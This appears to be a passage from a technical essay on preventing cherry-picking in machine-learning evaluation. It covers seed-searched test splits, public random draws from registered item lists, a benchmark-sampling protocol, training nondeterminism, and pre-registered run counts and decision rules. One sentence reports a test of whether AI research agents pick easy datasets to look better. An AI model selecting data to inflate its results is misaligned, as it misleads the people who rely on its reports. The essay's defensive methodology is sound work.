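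If a dataset contains an item twice under different names, a 10% evaluation split puts only one of the copies in the evaluation set 18% of the time. Hashing the content instead of the name solves this only for exact copies. Near-copies, such as two crops of one photograph, need a shared group name in the registered list.

Stratifying matters most when a class is rare. If 50 of 5,000 items are positive, a 10% test set contains five positives on average, but about 3% of draws contain one or none. Taking the five positive items and the 495 negative items with the smallest hashes ensures that the test set contains five positives.

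### Why splits are easier to game than seeds

Once a developer has scored a finished model on every available item, they can try a new test set drawn from those items by averaging the existing scores, without rerunning the model.

Suppose a model answers 3,500 of 5,000 items correctly, or 70%, and the developer reports its accuracy on a random test set of 500. The standard error of that figure is

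√(0.7 × 0.3/500 × 0.9) = 1.9 percentage points,

where the factor 0.9 allows for the test set being a tenth of the pool. The best-of-n formula gives 3.24 standard deviations for a thousand tries and 4.86 for a million. The best of 1,000 splits therefore gains about 6 points and the best of a million about 9, so the developer can report 76% or 79% for a model that scores 70%.

Rivest estimates that a typical laptop computes about a million SHA-256 hashes a second. Each split takes 5,000 hashes, so the laptop can generate a thousand splits in five seconds and a million in under an hour and a half. Anyone who checks the seed selected from such a search will find that it produces exactly the published test set.

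Comparisons between models are just as vulnerable. If two models have the same accuracy but exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the items, the difference between their scores on 500 items also has a standard error of 1.9 points. The best of 1,000 splits then shows a false six-point improvement.

For a finished model, the simplest remedy is to report the score on all 5,000 items, which leaves nothing to select. This is not possible if the other 4,500 items are training data. Gaming the split then takes more computation, but it does not require a new training run for each candidate split. A developer can train ten models, each without a different tenth of the data, and score every item with the model that was not trained on it. The developer can then search for a split whose test items are easy and train the final model on the rest. The gain shrinks to the extent that the final model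 does well on different items.

The choice of held-out data can affect a score more than randomness in training does. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) reports results from three seeds, two of which happened to hold out the same planning problems. Scores from those two differed by 1.5 points, due to training alone. The third seed held out different problems and moved the score by 11.0 points. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) tests models on people who were not in the training data. Changing only the split seed moved the AUC on one dataset from about 0.62 to 0.82 across six seeds, and which of three models scored highest depended on the seed. On a second dataset, 23 seeds mostly gave AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

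A plan can reduce this dependence by deriving many splits from M and reporting the average. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) recommends repeated splitting to make scores more precise. On real data, averaging 20 splits made a score as precise as a single test set up to about 11 times larger. Averaging also limits gaming. In the 5,000-item example, the average over 20 independent splits varies 4.5 (√20) times less than a single split, so the best of 1,000 seeds would gain 1.4 points instead of 6. If the rest of the data is used for training, this requires 20 training runs.

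### Drawing before training or after freezing

If developers will train a model under a split, they need to know the split beforehand so they can keep the test items out of the training data. Having a beacon draw the split before training prevents them from choosing one because it gives good scores. But they can still secretly train on the test items, or try fifty versions of the model on them and report the best.

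A draw prevents more manipulation if it happens only after the developer has finished the model and registered its hash. A beacon output then selects the test items. The developer can't tune the model to items that nobody has selected yet, and can't substitute another model without changing the hash. Colorado's election audits use the same order, which *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) recommends for election audits in general.

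The later draw protects against training on the test items only if the developer had no access to the pool. A model trained on all 5,000 candidates will do well on any 500 of them. The pool therefore has to come from an outside party, from data collected after the model was finished, or from a program that generates new items.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) works out how to use a public draw with a generator, a program that turns a random string into a test item. The parties first fix the generator, the model, the scoring rules and the rule for deriving the strings. A later lottery result or beacon output determines the strings, so anyone can reproduce the test set.

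The model's owner runs the model once on the whole set. By a standard bound, about 6,600 items are enough to estimate five rates, such as accuracy and the share of harmful answers, each to within two points with 95% confidence.

An auditor can check the owner's reported average by independently scoring 150 of the items, chosen at random. If the average is wrong by two percentage points, at least 2% of the reported results must be false, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is at most 0.98^150, or less than 5%. The auditor must keep the choice of items secret until the owner has submitted all the results. Otherwise, the owner could report those 150 correctly and falsify others.

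The resulting figure applies to generated items, which may differ from real ones. Couteau and colleagues define the mismatch, τ, as the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. An overall rate can be off by at most τ, but the error for a small group can be much larger. If the group makes up a share β of the generated data, the bound is 2τ/(β − τ). With τ = 1% and β = 5%, that allows an error of up to 50 percentage points. The method does not measure τ, and Couteau and colleagues do not report an implementation.

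Even a fairly drawn test set becomes less useful once it is public. Other websites may copy the items, and later models may then train on them. An honest developer can use the published list to filter out exact copies, but rephrased versions are harder to catch. Developers can also tune their next models to the published items. Drawing a new random 10% of the pool for each new model helps for a while, but ten draws expose about 65% of the pool.

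### Standard splits and random splits

Many research fields have used a single standard split for years. This prevents authors from choosing their own, but it also gives each field time to adapt its methods to the same test items.

In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) retrained six taggers, programs that label each word's part of speech, on a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text. On the standard split, every difference between two taggers was statistically significant. They then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits. Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger was significantly better than its nearest rival, LAPOS, on only one split and scored worse on two. On a re-annotated version of the text, it was never significantly better and scored worse on 14 splits. Gorman and Bedrick recommended adding random splits and correcting for multiple comparisons.

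Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are too easy. In all seven language tasks they tested, scores on random splits overstated performance on new text from similar sources. For example, a model for detecting whether two words in a sentence had been swapped made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on new text. Random splits could also lead to the wrong ranking of models. Removing one layer from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its error reduction relative to random guessing from 96.2% to 95.2% on random splits, but raised it from 92.7% to 93.0% on new text.

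Gorman and Bedrick had noticed part of the reason themselves. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training document and only once in the test set. A random split of sentences would divide that document between the training and test sets, so much of the vocabulary in its test sentences would also appear in the training data.

Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independent test sets. Where those don't exist, they recommend making the test data deliberately different from the training data, for example by testing on the longest sentences. Results on these biased splits came closer to results on new text, but were still often too optimistic. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) reports no consensus in the literature and mentions a speech-recognition study that favoured random splits.

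Testing on random splits shows whether a ranking depends on one particular test set, while testing on new text shows whether it holds for the data that users will have. A public draw can only ensure that nobody chose the split because of its result.

Public draws also work with biased splits. One of Søgaard and colleagues' methods picks a random sentence and puts its nearest neighbours in the test set, and M could determine which sentence it picks. A developer could hash document names instead of sentences to keep each document's sentences together. The registered plan has to specify which rule applies.

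### Samples and benchmarks chosen to look good

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how to hand-pick a sample so that comparing it with the full data does not reveal the selection.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and publishes a sample of its decisions as evidence of fairness. It can hide the gap by including 100 men and 100 women, with 50 approvals in each group. But if it picks the individuals carelessly, their ages or incomes may look unusual. The researchers' algorithm therefore looks for the sample that has the required numbers of approvals and otherwise stays as close as possible to the full data. It treats the search as a transport problem, minimising the total distance that the points of one dataset would have to move to match the other.

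They tested the method on synthetic loan decisions and two real datasets, one of them from criminal justice. It reduced the measured unfairness, and its samples were hard to distinguish from honestly drawn ones using statistical tests, even when the tester had independent data from the same source.

The lender could also get its result by grinding through seeds. About one in 400 random samples of 100 men and 100 women would show no advantage for men, so a few hundred seeds would probably be enough. With a public draw from a registered list, readers can recompute the sample instead of judging whether it looks random.

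Developers can choose whole datasets in the same way. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared logistic regression with gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, on 66 datasets. Gradient boosting was better on average, but someone who reported only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression could claim the opposite. There are about 8.9 million ways to choose five datasets from 66, or about 23 bits of freedom. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) made a poor method look good by reporting only twenty selected datasets. It also points out that outsiders can hardly ever tell whether authors chose a subset before or after seeing results.

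AI systems that carry out research may also choose datasets selectively. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test of whether such systems favor easy datasets when choosing four from 20 of varying difficulty. A developer can remove the choice by evaluating on every dataset in a registered list, or by hashing each dataset's name with M and using the datasets with the smallest hashes.

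### NoCherry

The owner of a private benchmark has a particular problem. If the owner publishes the questions, developers can train on them. If the owner keeps them secret, nobody else can check their quality. The owner could publish a sample, but might pick the best questions. In November 2026, Karamuk and colleagues proposed a protocol called NoCherry, which combines a registered list with a public draw to solve this:

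1. The owner hashes each item together with its own secret 32-byte random string, called a salt, so that nobody can use the hashes to confirm a guessed question.
2. The owner signs the list of hashes, together with the share of items to reveal and the number of the current drand round. This number is the anchor.
3. The owner sends the signed list to several registration servers with independent operators. Each server records the time and later returns a signed receipt.
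4. The drand value published two rounds after the anchor selects the items, either with a threshold for each item or with a shuffle of the list.
5. The owner reveals the selected items and their salts. Anyone can recompute the selection and check every item against its hash. A selected item that the owner doesn't reveal counts as a failure.

The servers have no access to the unrevealed items. They use drand's three-second quicknet rounds and reject any list that arrives less than a second before the selecting round. This gives the owner between two and five seconds to reach every server.

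The anchor is necessary because messages reach the servers at slightly different times. Karamuk and colleagues tested three local servers with the real beacon. When each server used the next round after a list arrived, and arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds, the servers chose different rounds in 30 of 60 trials. With the anchor, all 807 accepted submissions used the right round. The test did not include the delays of a real wide-area network.

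The owner cannot falsify the registration time if at least one of the servers that a reader requires is honest.

### How likely a sample is to catch bad items

Suppose k of the n items are bad, and the protocol reveals m of them. With the shuffle, the chance that at least one bad item is in the sample is

1 − C(n − k, m)/C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With a threshold that selects each item with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Both formulas assume that a reviewer who sees a bad item will recognise it.

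The size of the benchmark barely affects the chance that a sample includes a bad item. With ten bad items and a 10% sample, the chance of catching at least one is 0.670 for a benchmark of 100 items, 0.653 for 1,000 and 0.651 for 10,000. The number of bad items matters far more, and so does the number of samples the owner can draw. An owner could register five versions of the same list, changing only the salts or the order of the items, and show readers only the version whose sample looks best.

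| Bad items among 1,000 | Chance that all escape a 10% sample | Chance with five hidden attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

Hidden attempts also make penalties less effective at deterring cheating. With one bad item and a 10% sample, a penalty of nine times the gain removes the expected benefit of cheating, but with five hidden attempts the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

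### One commitment per name

NoCherry uses names to limit hidden attempts. A name consists of the owner's public key, a label for the series of audits and a number within the series. Each server must accept only one list per name. A reader, such as a company that relies on the benchmark, decides in advance which name and servers to accept, and requires receipts for the same list from every one of those servers. If at least one of them follows the rule, only one list can qualify.

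The owner could still try to abandon a bad draw by claiming that one server failed to respond and starting again under a new name. The drand value is public, so the owner knows which items it selects before any reader sees a receipt. To prevent this, the reader asks the servers directly what they registered. If any server holds a list that the owner signed under the agreed name, the audit uses that list and fails unless the owner supplies all the receipts and selected items. The reader accepts a new name only if every server answers and none has a list under the agreed name.

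Because of this strictness, a genuine server failure can cause an honest audit to fail. Allowing more time before the selecting round would make this less likely.

The rule doesn't protect a reader who accepts any name or key, since anyone can create a new key for free. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry for a video benchmark that admits institutions by invitation and gives each a single identity, but they have not yet reported results from it.

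### What the list leaves out

NoCherry shows that a sample was drawn fairly from the registered list, but not that the list was the right population. An owner with 1,000 questions, 200 of them flawed, can register only the 800 good ones. Every receipt will be valid and every sample will contain only good questions, even though the owner still scores models on all 1,000.

Election officials have the same problem with missing ballots, so they separately check that the paper records are complete. A benchmark owner could similarly score models only on registered items and publish the hashes of the items behind each score. The 200 flawed questions would then either be among the registered items, where a sample could catch them, or have no effect on any score.

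## Why a fixed seed does not fix a training run

Anyone with the registered list and the master value can recompute an evaluation split and get the same test items. An elliptic-curve seed works the same way. A training seed is different because it sets only the random choices in a long computation with many other inputs.

| | Curve seed | Training seed |
|---|---|---|
| What the seed settles | The curve's coefficient | Starting weights, data order and other random choices |
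| Other inputs | A prime, a hash function and public tests | Code, data, settings, software versions, and the type and number of chips |
| Arithmetic | Whole numbers, without rounding | Rounding at nearly every step |
| Cost of repeating it | Moments on a laptop | As much computation as the original run |
| Result of repeating it | The same curve | The same model only under special conditions |

### Sums that depend on their order

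Training software stores most numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This rounding can make a long sum depend on the order of the additions.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4, depending on how its chips divide the work. The exact total is 101.2. If one chip adds the numbers from left to right, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. The same happens with the next two numbers, so the total is 100. If two chips share the work, one adds 100 and 0.4 and gets 100, while the other adds 0.4 and 0.4 and gets 0.8. Their results add up to 100.8, which rounds to 101.

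Standard 32-bit numbers keep about seven significant digits, while BF16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, keeps between two and three. Every matrix multiplication adds up products of such numbers, and chips that train a model together must also add up the weight adjustments each has computed from its share of the data.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes what determines the order of additions. The program divides the work among chips and among the parts of each chip, so a different number of chips gives a different grouping. Some operations let each part of a chip add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing. Some software also times several implementations of an operation and picks the fastest, which may add in a different order. The division among chips stays the same until someone changes the setup, but the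 effects of timing can differ between two runs on the same machine.

Different types of chip add further discrepancies. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that some chips round once when computing a × b + c and others round twice, and that Apple's graphics processors (GPUs) treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them. The random number generators differ too.

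Parallel chips can give repeatable results, however. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical bits every time. Language-model services still give varying answers because they process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service, and it affects the order in which numbers are added. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

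### How training amplifies a rounding difference

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If one weight differs in its last digit, the next step adjusts many weights slightly differently, so the step after that starts from a larger difference.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed. They then trained it again after changing one weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The difference grew to 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. When training ended after 500 passes, the models were still different, though both were about 90% accurate.

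They also trained 100 models for each source of variation, varying only that source. One source was cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of basic neural-network operations. It has no seed, so a developer can only switch its nondeterminism on or off.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
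| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the training images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN only, all seeds fixed | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four sources had separate effects that added up, varying all four together would give a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The observed figure was 0.26, hardly more than for any one source alone. A single small disturbance is enough to change the course of training, and further disturbances add little variation. This also explains why fixing only one of a language model's two seeds removed so little variation in the experiment described earlier.

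A developer who commits to every seed but leaves cuDNN's nondeterminism on can still run the training ten times and keep the best result, for an expected gain of 0.34 points. With a free choice of seeds, the expected gain would be 0.40 points.

The amplification occurs only in networks with at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, no test prediction changed. The disturbance doesn't have to occur at the start of training. Runs that were identical for the first 50 passes varied almost as much by the end as runs that differed from the beginning, and variation declined only gradually as the researchers introduced the disturbance later.

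Other experiments found variation between same-seed runs in quite different systems. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which introduced an industry test of training speed, reports that a program learning to play Go needed considerably different amounts of training to reach its target even with the seed fixed. *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (2025) reports that a network that arranges its own parts in a tree produced a different tree when retrained with the same code, seed and GPU hardware.

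Changing the hardware or software can have a larger effect. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) ran three experiments five times each in all 52 combinations of 13 hardware and four software environments, for 780 results. The environment alone made accuracy vary by more than 6%. A developer could therefore run one seed in all 52 environments and report only the best result. If the results vary like independent runs, the best should be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

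### What deterministic training costs

On simple hardware, fixing the seed can be enough to make a training run repeatable. Ahmed and Lofstead (2022), in *Managing Randomness to Enable Reproducible Machine Learning*, trained small models on a laptop's processor. They left out every experiment that fixed both the seed and the training-to-test ratio, because repeating it would have produced the same model each time. They left parallel and GPU training for later work.

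Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same bits every time it runs on the same machine with the same software. A bitwise reproducible computation also gives those bits on different hardware. The deterministic modes of common training software provide only determinism.

Rhyner and colleagues collected the reported costs of several systems. The table includes some of them, together with Summers and Dinneen's figure for cuDNN.

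| System | What can change without altering the result | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| cuDNN's deterministic mode (2021) | Nothing | About 15% |
| NVIDIA's Megatron Core (2026) | Nothing | 2% |
| Thinking Machines Lab's method, for generating answers only (2025) | Batch size | 60–110% |
| CertiSum (2026) | Batch size, number and arrangement of chips, AMD or NVIDIA hardware | 12–61% |
| OPEN-1B (2026) | Type of hardware, with replays possible on a single device | 420–580% |

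These overheads are not strictly comparable, because the systems use different models and number formats. They can also fall quickly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers on the SGLang project reduced the overhead of Thinking Machines Lab's method to about 34%. *DASH* (2026) reports that throughput can drop by up to 37.9% when attention, one of the main operations in a language model, is made deterministic. It also reports that better scheduling makes the slowest part of deterministic attention up to 1.28 times as fast.

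CertiSum makes sums exact, so the order of addition doesn't affect them. It works with 4-bit numbers, which are all whole multiples of a common unit within each matrix row. The chip's 32-bit format can hold any whole number up to 2²⁴ without rounding. If the absolute values of the terms in a sum, measured in that unit, add up to less than 2²⁴, no partial total needs rounding and every order gives the same answer, as in the whole-number arithmetic that makes a curve seed easy to check. On a collection of educational web pages, 99.2% of matrix results needed no more than 24 bits. The software checks the condition with quick upper bounds and recomputes any result that fails.

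Rhyner and colleagues trained a language model with eight billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical final weights. They also changed the number of chips or the division of work every 40 steps, and the result still matched a run on a single chip. With the manufacturers' ordinary 4-bit software, however, the error measure differed between AMD and NVIDIA from the beginning. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, with peaks of 13% and 20%.

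Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn completed a pretraining run of OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens in 29.5 days. They fixed the order of every sum and published hashes that let others replay individual steps. Fixing the order slowed the arithmetic, which limited the model's quality because they could train on only a tenth as many tokens as the comparable model OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B's average benchmark score was 25.4, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

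Developers also have reasons to make training deterministic that are unrelated to selective reporting. Determinism helps them find bugs, and *DASH* describes it as increasingly standard in industry. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers, the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them may calculate different probabilities for the same word. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how to remove this difference on Google's chips.

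### New outcomes from the same seed

Even if training is deterministic on one machine, a developer can keep the same seed and get a different model by changing another setting. In Rhyner and colleagues' tests, repeating a run on two GPUs reproduced it exactly, but using four GPUs changed the result. Switching from two to four GPUs changed 18 times as many of the model's next-word predictions with 4-bit numbers as with BF16.

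Even if a plan specifies the seeds, the data and the main settings, the developer can still choose among four numbers of GPUs, three recent library versions, two implementations of attention and four micro-batch sizes (the number of examples a chip processes at once). These choices give 96 combinations, and no reader would object to any of them. If each combination acts like a new seed, the best of the 96 scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. For a fine-tuned model whose scores have a standard deviation of two points, that is a gain of five points.

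Changing even an unimportant setting can produce a new draw. Summers and Dinneen got one by changing a single bit of one weight, so changing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.1000001 would probably work too. Anyone who repeated the run with the published settings would get the published model, just as the BADA55 curves pass the published check. Each attempt still takes a full training run, so committing to the seeds doesn't increase the compute needed for selection unless the plan also fixes the other settings.

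Besides rounding, the number of chips can affect which examples go into each batch. Donaghy and colleagues point out that this happens in ordinary data-loading software. Their own loader defines a single sequence of training text from the seed and divides it among however many chips are available. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes another loader that keeps batches identical when the number of GPUs changes.

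Data order can have a large effect in special cases. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on arithmetic with remainders, using 0.3% of all possible problems. A network that saw the examples in a new random order on each pass reached 0.30% accuracy after 5,000 passes, while one that saw them in the same random order every time reached 99.5% within 659 passes. The task is artificial, and a comparable effect is unlikely in an ordinary language model. But the result shows why a plan has to specify whether the program reshuffles the data between passes, as well as the seed for shuffling.

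A developer can also try again by changing the evaluation setup, which is faster because it needs no training. Rhyner and colleagues asked an eight-billion-weight model 32 questions, always taking its most probable next word. Processing the questions in groups of four instead of one at a time changed three answers, even in deterministic BF16 mode. Doing this and splitting the model across four GPUs changed seven. They compared wording rather than correctness, so the effect on a benchmark score could be small. But a developer could try dozens of such setups in the time one training run takes.

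### What a plan has to fix

To prevent these new draws, the plan has to cover:

- the complete software, identified by a hash that includes drivers and low-level libraries;
- the model and number of the chips, and how the program divides the work among them;
- the number formats, the deterministic modes and the choice of implementation for each operation, with no selection by timing;
- the whole settings file, including apparently irrelevant entries such as how often the program saves the model;
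- the training data and a rule for their order that does not depend on the number of chips;
- the hardware, software and batch size for evaluation;
- what the developer will do if hardware fails, a bug appears or training becomes unstable.

vLLM's *Reproducibility* shows how detailed the entry on arithmetic can get. To repeat one reinforcement-learning setup exactly, users have to remove a particular attention library, turn on separate deterministic modes for generating answers and for training, and choose a fixed pattern for communication between chips.

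The trial runs described earlier, which use a made-up master value to find forgotten generators, also reveal any remaining nondeterminism if the developer extends them to a few hundred steps and compares hashes of the weights. If the hashes match, the developer can register them with the plan so that an outsider with the same hardware can try to reproduce them. Reproducing them doesn't show that the developer later followed the plan, which outsiders can check only by replaying parts of the real run.

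Fixing everything is realistic for a fine-tuning study that takes an afternoon on rented GPUs, but much harder for a long run. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes large training runs that take weeks while their software changes rapidly, and in which faulty hardware can silently corrupt calculations. A developer who promised never to update a library could have to choose between breaking the plan and continuing to train with a known bug.

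### Pretraining runs that change along the way

Developers usually pretrain a large model once and intervene when something goes wrong. If the loss spikes, they may return to an earlier checkpoint, skip some of the data or lower the learning rate. Each intervention changes the rest of the run, whatever the original seed was.

The carefully documented OPEN-1B run used seed 42 for everything, according to its published record. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each started from the latest checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues compared hashes and confirmed that the repeated steps matched the originals, so the restarts did not give them another random draw.

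They also had a rule for unstable steps. If the gradient norm, a measure of the size of the proposed weight adjustment, exceeded 5, the program skipped five steps. This happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, so it skipped ten of 80,957 steps. A rule like this fits easily into a registered plan because it leaves nothing to decide during training, but the wording has to be exact. The record also shows a norm of 7.06 at step 247, during warm-up, and no skip. The program presumably exempted the warm-up, although the written rule does not mention an exemption. Registering the code would avoid such gaps.

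The released run was not the first attempt, either. In an earlier run, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the planned total. The researchers traced this to a fault in their low-precision attention code, fixed it and removed a related part of the model. They had also changed how the model rounds its weights, after gradients grew out of control within about 2,000 steps. These were sensible repairs, and nothing suggests that anyone was selecting runs by benchmark score. But once the code has changed, starting again from seed 42 gives a new draw, so readers can learn little from the seed about how many attempts came before.

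Selecting a result through discretionary rollbacks takes less compute than selecting among complete reruns. A developer who responds to a spike by choosing among five saved copies, ten amounts of data to skip and two learning rates has 100 possible continuations. Testing one for 2,000 steps at OPEN-1B's usual speed would take about 16 hours, or 2.3% of the whole run, so testing ten would take less than a quarter of a run. If Summers and Dinneen's finding about late disturbances holds for language models, continuations that separate later are likely to differ less in their final results.

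Scores usually vary less between pretraining seeds than between fine-tuning seeds, so a developer has less to gain from picking the best pretraining run. Restarting unstable runs with a new seed can still hide failures. Two of the ten largest models trained by van der Wal and colleagues had loss spikes, a rate of one in five, but with only ten runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. None of the repeated runs used a model with more than three billion weights, so the spread for the largest current models is mostly extrapolated.

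For a large pretraining run, a committed seed is a minor part of the plan, and the rules for intervening matter more. If developers can't foresee every problem, they can at least register each intervention and the reason for it before continuing. This prevents them from openly trying several continuations and then inventing a reason for choosing the best one, though they could still do so in secret.

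### If the variation is only noise

One objection is that most of this variation makes no practical difference. Jordan's 60,000 runs, described earlier, support this objection, since nearly all their differences in accuracy were due to chance in a finite test set. Jordan also found real differences between runs only when the learning rate was high enough to start lowering accuracy. On this view, a developer with well-chosen settings can use any run and need not worry about nondeterminism.

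The size of this noise is predictable without repeated training. For problems with two classes, Jordan gives a simple formula, and the reasoning behind such a formula is short. Suppose a share q of runs label an item positive, and that among all items with the same q, a share q really are positive. A run then gets such an item wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance of its result on the item is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. If errors on different items are independent, a model with error rate e, tested on n items, has a score with standard deviation

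√(e/2n).

For an error rate of 10%, this gives the following values.

| Test items | Standard deviation (points) | Expected gain from the best of ten runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.54 |

Summers and Dinneen's classifier also had an error rate of 10% on 10,000 images, and their standard deviations were between 0.21 and 0.26. The comparison is rough because CIFAR-10 has ten classes rather than two, but it suggests that most of the variation they measured was test-set noise as well. That would explain why every source of variation had about the same effect, because once two runs have diverged, the spread in their scores depends mainly on the test set.

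The objection holds for claims about a released model, but not for claims about a method. If a method's advantage comes only from picking among runs that differ by noise, the method has no real advantage.

An easier protection than deterministic training is to draw the test items after the developer has frozen the model, as described earlier. Even if the developer tried 96 combinations of chips and libraries, the noise argument implies that each would have the same expected score on the new items. This works on any hardware and needs no exact replay, as long as the developer had no access to the pool from which the items are drawn.

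A fresh test set does not help when runs differ in actual quality, as they seem to have for the Greek-language model described earlier, because a model chosen from the better runs really is better. Claims about a method whose runs vary this way need several runs committed to in advance. Once developers report all of them, exact repetition matters less, because nondeterminism is one more source of the variation that those runs measure.

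## How many runs to commit to and how to judge them

A developer who has committed to ten seeds can still choose among results. They can report the median when the mean disappoints, leave out a run that crashed, or train five more models when the first ten fall just short. A plan for a claim about a method therefore has to fix five things besides the seeds:

- the number of runs for each method, including the baseline;
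- the summary statistic, such as the mean difference between runs with the same seed, and the point in training at which the developer measures it;
- the threshold for success;
- the treatment of runs that crash or diverge;
- a ban on adding runs after anyone has seen results.

### How the interval narrows

Suppose a developer trains both methods with each of n seeds and subtracts the baseline's score from the new method's score. The n differences have mean d and standard deviation s_d. The 95% interval for the mean difference is

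d ± t × s_d/√n,

where t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that allows for the uncertainty in s_d itself. The table uses s_d = 0.941 points, a value from a registered study described below.

| Seeds | t | Half-width of the interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 2.31 | 0.72 |
| 18 | 2.11 | 0.47 |
| 36 | 2.03 | 0.32 |
| 72 | 1.99 | 0.22 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the width of the interval, because the extra runs also improve the estimate of the spread. With 18 seeds, halving the width takes 54 more pairs of runs. A developer can estimate s_d from a few pilot runs and choose n so that the half-width is smaller than the expected gain. The pilot runs should use different seeds from the final runs and be excluded from the final average.

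### What counts as one run

Repeating an evaluation can't replace repeating the training. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examines a cyber-defence benchmark in which trained agents protect a simulated network. The paper continued one defender's training in three independent runs and scored each result three times against the same simulated attacker. The average changes in score for the three runs were −52.1, +69.8 and −124.2, and the training seed accounted for 90.4% of the variance. Because the nine scores come from only three independent training runs, the formula above gives an interval from about −279 to +208 for the average change, which is too wide to show whether more training helps.

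The same audit found that the authors' control score was the best of six evaluation draws, 40.3 points above the average. A baseline score that is high or low by chance can hide a real improvement or create a false one, so the plan has to commit to the baseline's runs too.

Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model raises a similar problem. MultiBERTs, a public collection of language models, includes 25 pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds each, for a total of 125 runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses one fine-tuned model from each pretraining seed, because runs that share a pretraining seed are related. On all three tasks, the variance among those 25 runs was within 20% of the variance among all 125.

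### Decision rules

The right threshold depends on the claim. To show that a method helps at all, a developer can require the whole interval to lie above zero. To exclude improvements too small to matter, the developer can also require a minimum gain.

A claim that two models are equally good needs a different rule, because a small study can miss a real difference. The developer has to declare a margin in advance, such as two points, and show that the interval for the difference lies inside it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 published claims that compressed models matched their originals and found that none had declared a margin in advance.

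*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), which tests how well people or models can predict which of three training setups will do best, uses a much stricter rule. It ran each setup with seeds 0 to 9 and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every rival's best. If the three setups were equally good, one of them would win this way about once in ten million cases. But a setup must be roughly 3.4 standard deviations better than two equal rivals to pass even half the time. The rule suits quiz questions, which need a clear answer, but it would reject most useful improvements to a method.

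Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, required a significant result on at least two of three seeds. The study tested whether a misleading description makes a model worse at completing design programs than a model trained without descriptions. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, results would meet this rule by chance 0.7% of the time. But all three seeds were tested on the same programs, so an unlucky set of programs could produce false positives on all three, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Xiao hashed the rules and analysis scripts before collecting the data they covered. A separate script then checked whether the sample was large enough, without calculating the direction of the effect.

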